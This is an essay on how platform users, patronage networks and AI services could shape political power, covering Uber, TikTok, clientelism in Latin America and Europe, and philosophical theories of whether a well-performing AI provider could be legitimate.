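The argument only requires users to be annoyed at the thought of losing something convenient, which is a mild fear of loss. They do not have to love the company. The argument also suggests that politicians will often give way before anyone complains, so open disputes are probably not typical, though they are easier to study.

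### Uber in New York and California

In July 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio backed a plan to limit the growth of Uber and other large car-hire companies in New York while the city studied congestion. Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app that showed users long waits or no cars and invited them to email the mayor and the city council. Within about a week City Hall dropped the limit and settled for a study.

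Uber's many satisfied users, along with its television advertisements and Governor Andrew Cuomo's support, protected the company for about three years. In 2018, New York's city council limited new licences for app-based cars, even though Uber had many more riders by then. The streets had become more crowded, and the suicides of several drivers in financial trouble had drawn attention to how little many drivers earned.

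In May 2016, Uber and Lyft asked voters in Austin, Texas, to replace the city's rules requiring drivers to give fingerprints. The companies spent more than $8 million, far more than their opponents, but voters kept the rules by 56% to 44%. Uber and Lyft then stopped serving Austin, and returned in 2017 after the state legislature overruled the city.

The companies won a much bigger victory in California. A 2019 state law would have made most of their drivers employees, with rights such as a minimum wage and paid sick leave. Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies put Proposition 22 on the ballot to keep drivers as independent contractors, with some new benefits. In August 2020, after a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to obey the law, both prepared to suspend their services in the state, but an appeals court then gave them more time. They also campaigned for the measure through their apps. In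 November about 59% of voters approved it.

The companies spent about $200 million, roughly ten times as much as their opponents and a record at the time for a California ballot measure. About a quarter of likely voters were still undecided in September, so advertising could have mattered a great deal. The vote fits Culpepper and Thelen's argument, but the companies' spending advantage could also explain it, and more simply.

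### TikTok

TikTok, a video app with about 170 million users in the United States, had less success with Congress. In March 2024 the House of Representatives was considering a bill to ban the app unless ByteDance, its Chinese owner, sold it. TikTok showed users a full-screen notice urging them to phone their representatives, and calls flooded congressional offices. The committee handling the bill approved it the same day by 50 votes to none. The full House passed it the following week by 352 to 65, and a revised version became law in April.

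Many of the callers were too young to vote. Some members of Congress also took the calls as proof of the danger, since a foreign-owned company had mobilised Americans so quickly. An appeal to users can therefore backfire when a company is accused of having too much influence over them.

The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, and TikTok shut down in the United States the next night. In its notice to users, the company said that Donald Trump, who would take office on 20 January, had indicated he would work on a solution. Trump promised to delay the ban, and the app came back about half a day after it shut down, with a message crediting him. He signed an order delaying the ban on his first day in office and extended the delay several times. In January 2026 a new company took over the American business, with ByteDance keeping a stake of just under a fifth.

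Trump tried to ban TikTok in 2020, but later said he had a "warm spot" for it because he believed it had helped him with young voters. Jeff Yass, a major Republican donor, had a large stake in TikTok's owner, ByteDance, through his investment firm, though Trump said the two men had not discussed the app. Nobody outside Trump's circle can tell how much each of these things mattered.

During the shutdown, Trump could restore a popular service within hours, and TikTok told its users that he deserved the credit. Members of Congress had no such opportunity in March 2024, when voting against the bill would only have helped to prevent a future loss. The episode is better evidence that an executive can win credit by protecting a service than that users can stop a law. TikTok was also not an essential service, and many users tried other video apps before it shut down.

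### Separating users from campaign money

Every company in these disputes relied on more than its users. Measuring the users' effect would require comparing two similar companies with equal budgets, only one of which had many users. A 2022 vote in California came close to such a test. DraftKings, FanDuel and other gambling companies spent well over $100 million supporting Proposition 27, which would have legalised online sports betting, but more than 80% of voters rejected it. Californians could not legally use the service, so few had anything to lose if the measure failed.

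The comparison suggests that having users helped Uber and Lyft in 2020. But Native American tribes that ran casinos spent more than $100 million against Proposition 27, while the opponents of Proposition 22 had little to spend. In Austin, the companies lost despite having users and far more money than their opponents.

These cases fit a weaker version of Culpepper and Thelen's argument. Users give a company a political advantage, but voters may still side against it, and politicians may override users when they think something more important is at stake. This advantage is also hard to separate from the influence of money, because a platform can send its users political messages at almost no cost while other campaigns must pay for advertising. An AI company could do the same through its chatbot. AI companies also spend money on elections, so it will be just as hard to separate the two influences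 in future disputes about AI.

### What Americans think of AI companies

Using a service is not enough to make people support its provider. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, but in the United States in 2026, most people wanted the government to restrain AI companies.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of Americans said AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society (NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Poll*). The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Millman (2026) reports in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* that distrust of large technology companies crosses party lines.

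Those results cover everyone, including people who never use AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more useful here because it also breaks down answers by how often people use AI.

| | Want more regulation | More hopeful than anxious | More anxious than hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Americans | 66% | 27% | 40% |
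| Frequent users of AI | 62% | 40% | 26% |

Among people who rarely or never used AI, only 11% were more hopeful and 58% were more anxious. So frequent users feel much better about AI than other people do, but they want regulation almost as much. Even among those who said they loved AI, 57% wanted more regulation. When Navigator Research also asked people to choose the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, only 21% included AI companies, while 48% included independent experts.

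People can also like what AI does for them and dislike its wider effects. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally, while 57% said it was bad for society (*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, The Pulse of NH). These views are consistent, just as someone who could not live without electricity may still want the government to control electricity prices.

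These surveys are strong evidence that widespread use does not automatically produce political loyalty. They also count against the idea that good service leads most customers to trust a company to regulate itself. Frequent users are only slightly less willing than other people to see AI companies regulated. If gratitude to these companies or identification with them were common and politically powerful, the difference should be much larger.

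The surveys are much weaker evidence about fear of losing a service. Most chatbot users could switch to another chatbot, so they have little to fear, and the polls cannot show how they would behave if they depended on one. Respondents were also judging regulation in general, which many may expect to make AI safer without taking anything away from them. Opinion can change when a rule threatens a particular service. Support for banning TikTok fell from 50% of Americans in March 2023 to 32% in the summer of 2024 in Pew Research Center surveys, as a ban became a real possibility. Similarly, in a poll for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most people wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Pollsters would learn more by asking frequent users whether they would accept a law that suspended their AI assistant for a month.

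People who want regulation may also care more about other issues when they vote. In an October 2026 Navigator Research poll, 21% of Americans put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to address, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living. A minority of users who feared losing a service could have more influence than a larger group with mild opinions. But the share who put AI in their top five had tripled since December 2025, so a company that counts on voters not caring is taking a growing risk.

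These polls all concern companies or AI in general, but a government may find it easier to gain support from a service. PANES won support for the Uruguayan government that introduced it, and Trump took credit for restoring an app he did not own. A president who promised to keep everyone's AI doctor running could win support from people who needed it, even if they distrusted the company that built it.

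## Patronage: services in exchange for political support

Patronage means giving or withholding benefits according to political support. A president who controls an AI medical service would be using patronage if patients lost their appointments for signing a petition against him, but not if he kept the service running for everyone and asked nothing in return. Whoever controls the service may state the condition openly or leave people to infer it.

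Political scientists define patronage, or clientelism, in many ways, but according to Hicken (2011), in *Clientelism*, every definition makes the benefit conditional on political support. In Hicken's account, politicians give patronage to people who have voted for them or will, whereas a programmatic benefit might go to people who are poor or farm for a living.

| Practice | What decides who benefits | Example |
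|---|---|---|
| Programmatic benefit | Public rules | Every household below an income limit gets cheap electricity |
| Constituency service | Who asks for help | A member of parliament chases a late pension for any resident who writes to her |
| Bribery | A payment for a particular act | A policeman takes cash to forget a fine |
| Patronage | Political support, usually over many years | A family keeps its cheap electricity as long as it goes to the party's rallies |

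The same good can appear in more than one row. Thaksin Shinawatra's party in Thailand won poor rural voters with cheap healthcare and debt relief for farmers, and people in districts that voted for the opposition also got both. In Singapore in the 1980s, the government began counting votes by ward, which is roughly one apartment block. Hicken writes that the ruling party then tied housing services to the results, and blocks that had supported the opposition could expect to be last in line for repairs and improvements.

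### Perverse accountability

Stokes (2005), in *Perverse Accountability*, explained that patronage survives the secret ballot because the party and the voter expect to deal with each other for years, and the party can often guess how she voted. If they dealt only once, neither would have a reason to honour the bargain. The voter could take a bag of food and then vote as she liked, and a party that had promised the food for after the election could keep it. Stokes called this perverse accountability because parties hold voters to account for their votes, whereas voters normally hold parties to account for what they did in office.

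Her evidence came from Argentina, where operatives of the Peronist party lived among the people whose votes they wanted. One was responsible for about 40 voters and had ten bags of food to give them. Another was asked what she did about a person who seemed to have taken favours and voted for someone else. She replied, "He's dead. He died, forever." In a 2003 survey of 2,000 people, 37% thought party operatives could find out how someone in their neighbourhood had voted, even though the ballot was secret. That belief may be enough for the party, because voters act on the risk they think they face.

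Argentine parties also printed their own ballot papers, and operatives handed them to voters on the way to the polls. Stokes estimated a 13% chance that a poor voter who used a paper from an operative had received a gift and let it influence her vote, compared with 7% for a similar voter who picked up her paper in the booth. Operatives may simply have given papers to people who already supported their party, though they told Stokes they concentrated on the undecided. Argentina switched to a single official ballot paper for national elections in 2025, which removed this way of watching voters.

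### When a threat is strong enough

A simplified version of Stokes's model has three quantities:

- **p** is the chance that the patron detects and punishes disloyalty.
- **b** is the value to the voter of the benefit she would lose.
- **c** is the cost to her of acting against her own preference.

A voter complies if p × b is greater than c, where p is the chance that the patron catches and punishes disloyalty, b is the value of the benefit she would lose, and c is the burden of complying. Suppose c is 2. If the benefit is a bag of food worth 10, the patron must catch and punish more than one disloyal voter in five. If it is an essential service worth 100, the patron must catch and punish only more than one in fifty. These numbers are only an illustration, but essential services suit patronage well because a patron who controls one can manage with poor information about people's loyalty.

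In Stokes's full model even less monitoring is necessary, because a voter who is caught loses the benefit for good. The model replaces p with a larger number, λ (lambda):

λ = pβ / (1 − β + pβ)

Here β (beta), between 0 and 1, is how much the voter values a benefit at the next election compared with the same benefit now. The table compares the two versions for a patient voter, with β at 0.9 and c still at 2.

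| Value of the benefit | Chance of detection needed if she loses it once | Chance needed if she loses it for good |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 5 | about 1 in 36 |
| 100 | 1 in 50 | about 1 in 440 |

Most people who lost an essential service would eventually find a replacement, so a realistic figure lies between the two columns. The longer a replacement takes, the closer the figure is to the right-hand column.

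Patronage usually fades as countries grow richer, because food parcels mean less to people with good incomes. Stokes estimated that a wealthy Argentine had only a 0.2% chance of receiving a gift and being swayed by it. But money doesn't protect people from losing something that has no substitute, so an engineer who doesn't need free rice might still worry about losing her bank account.

Threats are also cheaper than gifts. The organiser with ten bags of food could reward at most ten of her 40 voters. Someone with the power to cut off their electricity could threaten all 40 without buying anything, because the voters already had the service.

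But threats can also anger voters, who may then find obedience harder to bear. In the model, c may rise along with b.

### Patrons with a monopoly

*Monopoly and monitoring* (Medina and Stokes, 2007) studies patrons who alone control something voters need. According to Hicken, it distinguishes political monopolies, which a patron holds only while in office, from economic monopolies, which the patron keeps regardless of who wins the election.

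The Christian Democrats had a political monopoly in Naples and Palermo in the 1950s and 1960s. They filled the city bureaucracies with people who promised their votes, and a politician's recommendation counted for more if he had won more personal votes at the last election. An employee's prospects, and his relatives' chances of a job, therefore depended on how well his patron did in elections. This gave him a reason to want his patron to win even if nobody could tell how he voted.

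Voters can end a patron's political monopoly by removing him from office, but they have to act together. Anyone who votes against him risks punishment if too few others do the same. Hicken notes that a client acting alone has almost no way to punish a patron. Rivals may also choose not to run against a patron who looks certain to win.

A monopoly also raises the amount a challenger must spend to win. *A Spatial Model with Endogenous Linkage Strategies* (Kselman 2011) summarises an earlier model by Medina and Stokes in which the incumbent spreads the monopoly good evenly over all voters, while the challenger tries to buy just enough votes to win. In a hypothetical election with 100 voters who care only about what they receive, an incumbent has 1,000 units to give away. If he gives everyone 10, a challenger has to offer slightly more than 10 to each of 51 people, or about 510 in all. If he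 gives 20 each to 50 favoured voters, she can win the other 50 for almost nothing and needs to outbid him for only one more, so she spends little more than 20 in total. Someone who controls a service that everybody already uses starts with the benefits spread evenly.

### Mexico's PRI and PRONASOL

Mexico's long-ruling Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) routinely traded benefits, from small kitchen appliances to land titles and government jobs, for political support, as Magaloni describes in *Voting for Autocracy* (2006). To study this exchange, she analysed what each of Mexico's more than 2,400 municipalities received from PRONASOL, a poverty relief programme that ran from 1989 to 1994.

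The PRI knew the election result in every municipality, so it did not have to find out how any one person had voted. Local governments relied on the central government for money. According to a summary on adambrown.info of work by Díaz-Cayeros, Magaloni and Weingast, the PRI could credibly threaten to cut the funds of any municipality that elected the opposition. Opposition candidates had no access to that money, so they could not promise roads, water or electricity. An essay from the Hoover Institution calls the system tragic because citizens had to accept corruption and poor services, and brilliant because it made citizens help maintain it.

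The secret ballot does little to protect voters from a threat to punish their whole town. But such a punishment is crude because it also hurts the ruling party's supporters. If 55% of the town's voters choose the opposition, 45 of every 100 voters who lose the new road supported the ruling party. An individual also has little reason to change her vote out of fear, because one vote almost never decides who becomes mayor. The threat works mainly on people who vote for the result they want, and who want the money more than their preferred mayor.

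Mexican voters still elected their first opposition state governor in 1989, in Baja California, and an opposition president in 2000. Magaloni notes that scholars agree patronage was important to the PRI but disagree about how the exchange worked and how much it helped the party survive. The case is therefore better evidence that a ruling party used public money this way than of how many votes the spending won.

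### Venezuela's homeland card

Nicolás Maduro's government in Venezuela could track individuals. During an economic collapse, it distributed subsidised boxes of food through local committees known as CLAP. The Miami Herald reported that, by some accounts, 70% of the population came to rely on the boxes to supplement their diets. To get the food, people often had to show a "homeland card", an electronic identity card that also gave access to subsidised medicine and cash bonuses.

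The Wilson Center, an American research institute, describes a live link between the card and records of each holder's social security, public housing, public employment and health services. The EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, reports that the wider system also holds information on relatives, friends, neighbours and bank transactions, so the authorities can map the social ties even of people who never registered. The system's website is registered to the ruling party, not a government agency.

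On election days, the party put up booths called Red Points next to polling stations. Penfold writes in *Food, Technology, and Authoritarianism in Venezuela’s Elections* that people had to renew their cards at these booths during the 2017 regional elections. He considers this use of hunger one of the government's most effective ways of influencing elections. Organisers could scan the cards to see who had voted and chase those who had not. Before the presidential election of May 2018, Maduro announced that he intended to reward people who registered at a Red Point after voting.

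A scan outside a polling station can show that someone voted, but not for whom. Many Venezuelans believed otherwise, and the OAS's *Preliminary Report on the Venezuelan Migrant and Refugee Crisis in the Region* cites numerous testimonies that officials used the card to check how people voted. In *Varieties of Clientelism*, Gans-Morse, Mazzuca and Nichter (2021) distinguish buying votes from buying turnout, which rewards likely supporters for going to the polls, and from buying abstention, which rewards opponents for staying at home. Parties can check turnout and abstention without breaking ballot secrecy. The Red Points were suited to buying turnout, which is risky when people's loyalty is uncertain, because an opponent who turns out to keep her food box can still vote for the opposition.

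Some people refused to vote when asked. Caracas Chronicles' *It's Ocariz or my CLAP* (2017) describes a young man who received a text message at about four in the afternoon asking him to vote, but stayed at home. It also reports that there were no Red Points in the middle-class parts of his state. Caracas Chronicles' *May 20* (2018) reports that the party asked its local activists in one Caracas district to bring 30 people each to the polls that year, instead of ten. They failed, despite earlier threats that people would lose their food boxes and that the government would stop handing out homes. Official turnout fell from almost 80% in 2013 to 46% in 2018, although a boycott by the main opposition parties explains much of the fall.

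In Venezuela's presidential election in July 2024, tally sheets that opposition volunteers collected from most polling stations showed their candidate winning by about two to one. The electoral council declared Maduro the winner without publishing detailed results. Years of control over food and other benefits had apparently failed to win him enough votes, and he stayed in office by other means.

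### Threats to cut welfare in Hungary and Romania

Patronage of this kind also exists inside the European Union. In *Conditionality and Coercion* (2019), Mares and Young describe how mayors and other local officials in Hungary and Romania offered welfare benefits to people willing to support their candidate, and threatened to take benefits away from others if they voted for someone else. Both countries had competitive elections, and the practice was illegal.

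Mares and Young classify these methods by whose resources a patron uses and whether he makes a promise or a threat. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| | Promise | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Public resources** | A mayor offers a family a welfare benefit | A mayor warns a family that it may lose its benefit |
| **Private resources** | A candidate hands out food | An employer warns workers that they may lose their jobs |

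They found that the mix varies with the social groups that support local politicians. For instance, a mayor might threaten claimants more readily in a village where his other voters resent them, because he would lose few votes and might even gain some.

A village mayor can know a lot about his voters without an electronic card. He may know whose brother campaigns for the opposition and who avoided him after the last election. In Argentina, Stokes found that people in smaller towns were more likely to receive gifts from parties and to respond to them. Because the ballot is secret, villagers can still promise the mayor their votes and then vote for someone else. Reporting him is more dangerous, because he may influence next month's payment.

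A mayor who controls the votes of welfare claimants can win a close local election but could not govern a country this way, because claimants are a minority. Applying the same pressure to a majority would require controlling something most people need.

### What AI could make cheaper

A brief search found no documented case from 2025 or 2026 of anyone using AI to give or withhold services according to political support. This is weak evidence that nobody has done so, since a patron would want to hide it. Parties use AI to choose and write their messages, and Global Voices' *How AI is used to influence global elections* (2026) describes companies experimenting with tools that make campaign targeting more effective. This is persuasion rather than patronage, because a voter who ignores a targeted message loses nothing. Whether AI persuades many voters is in dispute. *Don't Panic (Yet)* argues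 that people overestimated AI's influence on the 2024 elections, though those campaigns used much weaker models than today's.

AI could reduce a patron's need for brokers, the local operatives who deliver favours and watch voters. Brokers want to be paid, and they have their own aims. Dunning and Stokes, whose research Hicken reviews, found that party leaders prefer to spend on undecided voters, while brokers spend too much on loyal ones because they are easier to recruit. Such conflicts are a main theme of *Clientelism*, a survey of the research by Graham, Larreguy and Querubín (2026). An AI system could talk to millions of voters individually, remember what each had said, and follow the leaders' instructions. It might still be worse at the job than a neighbour. The young man in Venezuela who ignored a text message might have found it harder to refuse someone at his door whom he had known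 all his life.

Targeting would also become more efficient. A patron wastes benefits on people who would support him anyway and threats on people who never will. A model with access to data on people's spending, messages and family circumstances could estimate who is wavering and what they can't do without.

The officials who run a programme may also refuse to help a patron. Weitz-Shapiro, in *Curbing Clientelism in Argentina*, interviewed one who described her welfare office as "very independent" of the mayor and his political staff. Software that decides claims, by contrast, would apply a political condition if its controller could add one and nobody checked.

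AI could also infer the loyalty of far more people than brokers can. The Peronist organiser knew 40 people. A company or government that runs a popular assistant may hold years of conversations about users' work, health and opinions, and could use a model to search all of them for signs of dissent.

Finally, automation makes it easier to withdraw a service from one person. To stop one person's food box, somebody has to tell the people who deliver it, but an automated system could close an account, or make the service slower and less helpful for that person, without anyone nearby noticing.

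### What would still stand in a patron's way

AI monitoring would probably suppress open opposition more than it would change votes, at least while voters trusted the secrecy of the ballot. If software predicts a voter's loyalty from her friends and messages, without access to her ballot, the prediction will be the same whichever candidate she secretly chooses. She gains nothing by voting against her preference, but she can protect herself by avoiding friends who make her look disloyal and keeping her opinions to herself. A patron might get around ballot secrecy by demanding a photograph of each marked ballot paper, and software could check millions of them. However, where polling staff replace spoiled papers, a voter could photograph one and cast another.

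A patron can still coerce voters even if it often misjudges their loyalty. Suppose 1,000 of a town's 10,000 adults oppose the patron, and a model judges everyone's loyalty correctly 90% of the time. It will identify 900 of the opponents and wrongly accuse 900 of the other 9,000, so half of those who lose the service will be loyal. These mistakes weaken the threat, because people who comply may be punished anyway. If q is the chance that the patron punishes a loyal person by mistake, a voter complies when (p − q) × b is greater than c. In this example p − q is 0.8, so if an essential service is worth 100 and c is still 2, the threat easily works. It would fail only if the model were right no more than 51% of the time.

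Those 900 loyal people and their families would be furious, however. Baumgartner finds that Brazilian voters who lose benefits seem to punish incumbents, which suggests that even justified cuts are dangerous for an elected patron. He also has to tell people about the condition for it to change their behaviour, which makes it hard to hide from journalists and courts. An AI system needs fewer accomplices than a network of brokers, but one engineer could copy the instructions for the whole country, while a broker can usually expose only what happens in her own neighbourhood.

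Rival suppliers may offer the best protection. A voter stands to lose only the difference in value between the patron's service and the best substitute she can get. If the patron's service is worth 100 to her and a rival's is worth 95, her loss, b, is only 5, and the patron has to catch more than two in five disloyal voters. This protection would be weaker if a government could order every supplier to refuse the same customers.

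### Could a company be a patron?

Some political scientists use "patronage" only for benefits that come from public office, which would exclude companies. In the broader sense, a patron needs something to withhold and a political act to demand. Medina and Stokes describe a businessman in a small city in northeastern Argentina who owned petrol stations, a transport company and several other firms. In 1995 he backed a member of his own party for mayor, but the new mayor proved too independent. At the next election, in 1999, the businessman supported a competitor. The mayor was evidently popular, but he lost because his supporters felt pressure to vote for the businessman's candidate.

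Although one election in one small city is weak evidence, the businessman made people feel they should vote as he wished without seeking office himself. He also had an advantage over the Christian Democrats of Naples, because voters could not take away his petrol stations by electing someone else. But he could not control the man he had helped into office. A company that gets a candidate elected has the same problem, although it has more influence over the candidate if the government depends on its services.

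None of the companies in the American disputes over Uber and TikTok behaved like this. Uber asked its passengers for support, and those who ignored it could still order a car. Uber came closer to what the PRI did to opposition towns when it left Austin in 2016, after the city's voters kept the rules it opposed. Everyone in the city lost the service, however they had voted. But Uber left over rules that applied to its own business, and passengers soon had other apps.

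A large AI company would gain little by demanding votes from individual customers. It would lose paying customers, break the law in most democracies and risk exposure by its own staff, when it could get much of what it wanted by lobbying officials or bargaining over a contract. An owner who cared more about politics than profit might try anyway. A government has more use for individual votes and might order a company to make access to an AI service depend on them. The company would then be doing the work of the Argentine brokers, and its customers might never learn that a politician had set the conditions.

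## Whether good service makes power legitimate

A patron has to watch people and punish the disloyal. A ruler can often count on obedience without doing either if people believe the ruler is entitled to rule. If good service produced this belief, a controller could keep power with much less monitoring and punishment than the parties in Argentina or Venezuela needed.

A ruler is legitimate in the descriptive sense if people believe he is entitled to rule, and in the normative sense if he really is entitled to rule, whatever people believe. A medieval king whose subjects all thought God had chosen him was legitimate in the descriptive sense, even if they were wrong. An honestly elected president may lack descriptive legitimacy among voters who wrongly think officials rigged the count. Surveys can help measure legitimacy only in the descriptive sense.

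Descriptive legitimacy also differs from popular support. A woman who voted against the government may still think it has the right to tax her.

### Input and output legitimacy

In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, Scharpf (2003) writes that people who believe their government is legitimate feel obliged to comply with policies that go against their own interests, even when they could easily avoid punishment. He argues that in modern Western countries this belief rests on two kinds of argument. Input legitimacy comes from a government's responsiveness to what people want, mainly through elections. Output legitimacy comes from policies that solve people's common problems. For example, a town's decision to build a reservoir has input legitimacy if residents voted for it, and gains output legitimacy if the reservoir ends the town's water shortages.

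Scharpf denies that strength in either input or output legitimacy fully makes up for weakness in the other. In his account, output legitimacy requires good results along with courts, basic rights and other protections against rulers who abuse their power. A provider that performs well but answers to nobody would therefore fall short even on output legitimacy.

Nobody elects the people who set interest rates at an independent central bank, but a legislature can usually reverse their decisions or end the bank's independence by passing an ordinary law. Such banks are therefore a weaker counterexample than they may seem. The European Central Bank is harder to overrule, because its mandate is in a treaty that its member states can amend only unanimously.

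Scharpf also thinks the need for legitimacy grows with what is at stake. For decades few people questioned European institutions' right to make policy, because the policies did not seem to harm anything they cared about strongly. Similarly, few people might question an AI provider's right to make decisions until it closed a school or refused someone an operation.

*Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) adds "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on how openly and accountably an institution works between hearing what people want and delivering results. For example, a patient who loses her place on a waiting list may accept the decision more readily if she can read the rule behind it and challenge it.

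### Whether better services strengthen the belief

*Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) draws on a 2005 survey in which about 23,000 people in 18 African countries said whether the tax department, the courts and the police always had the right to make people obey. The average respondent had a 74% chance of accepting the tax department's authority, 78% for the courts and 82% for the police. The researchers then estimated how much these chances varied with people's opinions and circumstances.

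| What the respondent reported | Average rise in the chance of accepting authority |
|---|---|
| Officials are honest and enforce the law | 17.3 points |
| The government treats citizens and the respondent's ethnic group fairly | 8.4 points |
| The household never went short of food in the past year | 2.0 points |

The food question was the study's only measure of government performance, and it is a poor measure of public services because a household may eat well after a good harvest. The estimate for honesty and enforcement combines several beliefs, including whether the state would catch tax evaders, so part of it may reflect fear of punishment. People who like a government may also rate it highly on everything. The results suggest that fairness and competence matter, but they do not show that better clinics or schools matter less.

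Levi and colleagues found no sign that political rights or civil liberties affected acceptance of authority. The study covered so few countries that it could easily have missed a real effect. But the result is a reminder that people may accept the authority of a government that gives them little say. Levi and colleagues point out that legitimacy in this sense implies only that people acquiesce.

Research on fragile states deals more directly with services. Mcloughlin (2014) reviewed it in *When Does Service Delivery Improve the Legitimacy of a Fragile or Conflict-Affected State?* and found no simple relationship between better services and legitimacy. One reason is that people's expectations change. In Medellín, Colombia, rapid improvements in poor districts raised trust in government, but the effect faded as people came to take the services for granted. An AI provider that cut the wait for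 an operation from a year to a week might likewise be greatly admired at first, but later face complaints if the wait grew even slightly longer.

People also care who else gets the service. In Iraq, extending services to groups that had gone without reduced the state's overall gain in legitimacy. Who provides the service may matter too, but the evidence conflicts. Mcloughlin cites research by Sacks in Zambia, which found that people who credited services to charities, churches or foreign donors had less confidence in the government. Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, cites other research by Sacks in Zambia, which found that donors' aid improved relations between citizens and the state.

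*Service delivery, public perceptions and state legitimacy* (Nixon and Mallett, 2017) provides the best evidence on how opinions of government change over time. The research consortium interviewed more than 8,000 people in five countries affected by conflict twice, about three years apart. Services were rarely the main influence on how people saw their government. Changes of regime, ethnicity, gender and location were more strongly related to people's opinions, while the distance to a clinic and who ran it mattered very little. In several cases, opinions improved where people had a way to complain. Bad or unfair treatment made opinions worse. The researchers did not assign services at random, so other differences between people could explain some of these results.

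Levi has become more doubtful that services alone can make a government legitimate. She writes that legitimacy based only on services and some security is arguably "not legitimacy at all." She argues that people who obey in return for services will probably stop if they see others getting the services without obeying.

Her research with Ahlquist on American and Australian unions supports this. A union has to deliver good pay and conditions to keep its members' loyalty. But some dockworkers' unions also asked members to risk their pay or jobs by refusing to load ships in protest against apartheid. Members were more willing to make such sacrifices where they voted on leaders and contracts. An AI health provider could probably keep its patients by treating them well, but it might find it harder to persuade them to wait longer so that sicker people could go first.

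### The argument for the provider

Whether a good provider could be entitled to rule is a different matter. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave probably the best argument that it could in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He thought authority was justified when it served the people under it by helping them act on reasons they already had. Applied to an AI provider, the argument runs as follows:

1. People already have good reasons to protect their health, educate their children and pay their debts.
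2. They often act on these reasons better by following someone else's instructions than by relying on their own judgement. A patient who works out her own dose of a blood thinner will probably do worse than one who takes the dose her doctor sets.
3. To get this benefit, they have to let the instruction replace their own calculation. A patient who changes the dose whenever she has a hunch loses the advantage of having a doctor.
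4. On these matters, getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself.
5. The provider's instructions on health, schooling and payments meet these conditions.

The provider would then have authority over people on these matters. Payments fit the argument best, because everyone gains from using the same rules even if other rules would have worked equally well. Schooling fits it worst, because many parents think it is important to choose their child's education themselves, even if an expert would choose slightly better.

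This kind of authority also varies from person to person. A pharmacist who knows more than the provider about a certain drug has no reason to defer to the provider on that drug. And even if all five premises are true and give the patient a reason to take the pill, they don't entitle the provider to stay in place forever or give her a reason to prevent her country from changing providers.

### Equal say and the kind master

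Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people who have to live under common rules should have an equal say in making them. People disagree about what is just, and everyone makes mistakes. They also tend to favour rules that suit people like themselves, often without noticing. Someone who imposes his own view on the others, even with kind intentions, treats their judgement as worth less than his. An equal say lets everyone see that society treats them as equals.

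On this view, even what counts as better health care is partly a political question. A provider with a fixed budget might have to choose between saving more premature babies and replacing more hips. It could calculate how many years of life each would add, but it could not settle by calculation how many years of life are worth ten years without pain.

When everyone has an equal say, voters may choose badly. Christiano holds that a majority has no authority to take away the minority's vote or basic liberties, but he accepts that some decisions within those limits will be worse. A patient could die because voters preferred a worse hospital system. The strength of this objection depends on how much better the provider would have done.

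Philip Pettit's objection, in *Republicanism* (1997), is that people are unfree when someone has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it. His example is a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave can do as he likes, but only because his master allows it, and he has good reason to flatter the master and avoid annoying him. The users of a provider that no one could remove would be in the same position, however well it treated them.

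Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that the loss of freedom depends on how likely the master is to interfere. If he were certain never to do so, they would see little loss. The two sides disagree much less about real providers, because nobody can be certain what a company's next owner will do.

In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar applies similar concerns to computational systems that help some people exercise power over others by shaping what they can know, what they can have and what choices they face. He thinks such power needs justifying in three respects: what it is for, how it is used and who uses it. Good service helps justify only the first. Lazar also argues that those who govern through such systems owe the public enough explanation to judge whether they are governing legitimately. Software makes this more pressing because it can make a rule impossible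 to break. A driver can park illegally and contest the fine afterwards, but a customer cannot make a payment that the system blocks.

### A provider that never abuses its position

Consider as a test case a country where one AI provider runs health care, schooling and payments better than any government could. The provider is popular and never abuses its position, but nobody can remove or overrule it. The table gives each theory's verdict on this case, then on versions that change one condition at a time. None of the four philosophers discussed this example, so the verdicts are interpretations.

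| Change | Raz | Christiano | Pettit | Lazar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Legitimate wherever people do better by following it | Illegitimate, because people have no say in common rules | Illegitimate, because it is a kind master | Serves a good purpose, but nobody authorised it |
| **Real exit:** anyone can quickly switch to a service nearly as good | Little change | Acceptable for personal choices, but not for rules that bind everyone | Much better for those able to leave | Less power to justify |
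| **A vote:** a majority can change its rules or replace it | Depends on whether voters improve its decisions | Legitimate, if the majority respects basic rights | Better, but individuals still need protection | Settles who may govern, but not how |
| **A right of appeal:** an independent tribunal can reverse its decisions | Better, if the tribunal corrects more errors than it makes | Not enough, because people still have no say in the rules | Protects people under the rules, but the provider still writes them | Improves how it uses power |
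| **A public rulebook:** it has to publish its rules and follow them | Helps people know when to follow it | Not enough | Not enough, because it can rewrite the rules | Helps people judge it, but does not authorise it |

A real option to leave matters most for individuals, because people who can easily leave no longer depend on the provider. But a patient halfway through cancer treatment may not be able to switch safely, even if her neighbours can. The option to leave also does nothing about rules that only work if they cover everyone, such as isolation during an epidemic.

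The theories differ most over whether citizens should have a vote on how the provider is run. Suppose voters would make changes that cause 1,000 extra deaths a year. Under Raz's theory, those deaths are a direct reason not to give them a vote. Under Christiano's, the result would usually be acceptable, much as most people accept that a country may elect a government with a worse health policy. Pettit faces a further difficulty, because one vote among 40 million gives a citizen almost no control over the provider. He answers that she needs only an equal share of control. If she loses a fair vote, she can put the result down to bad luck, unlike a slave who suffers for displeasing his master.

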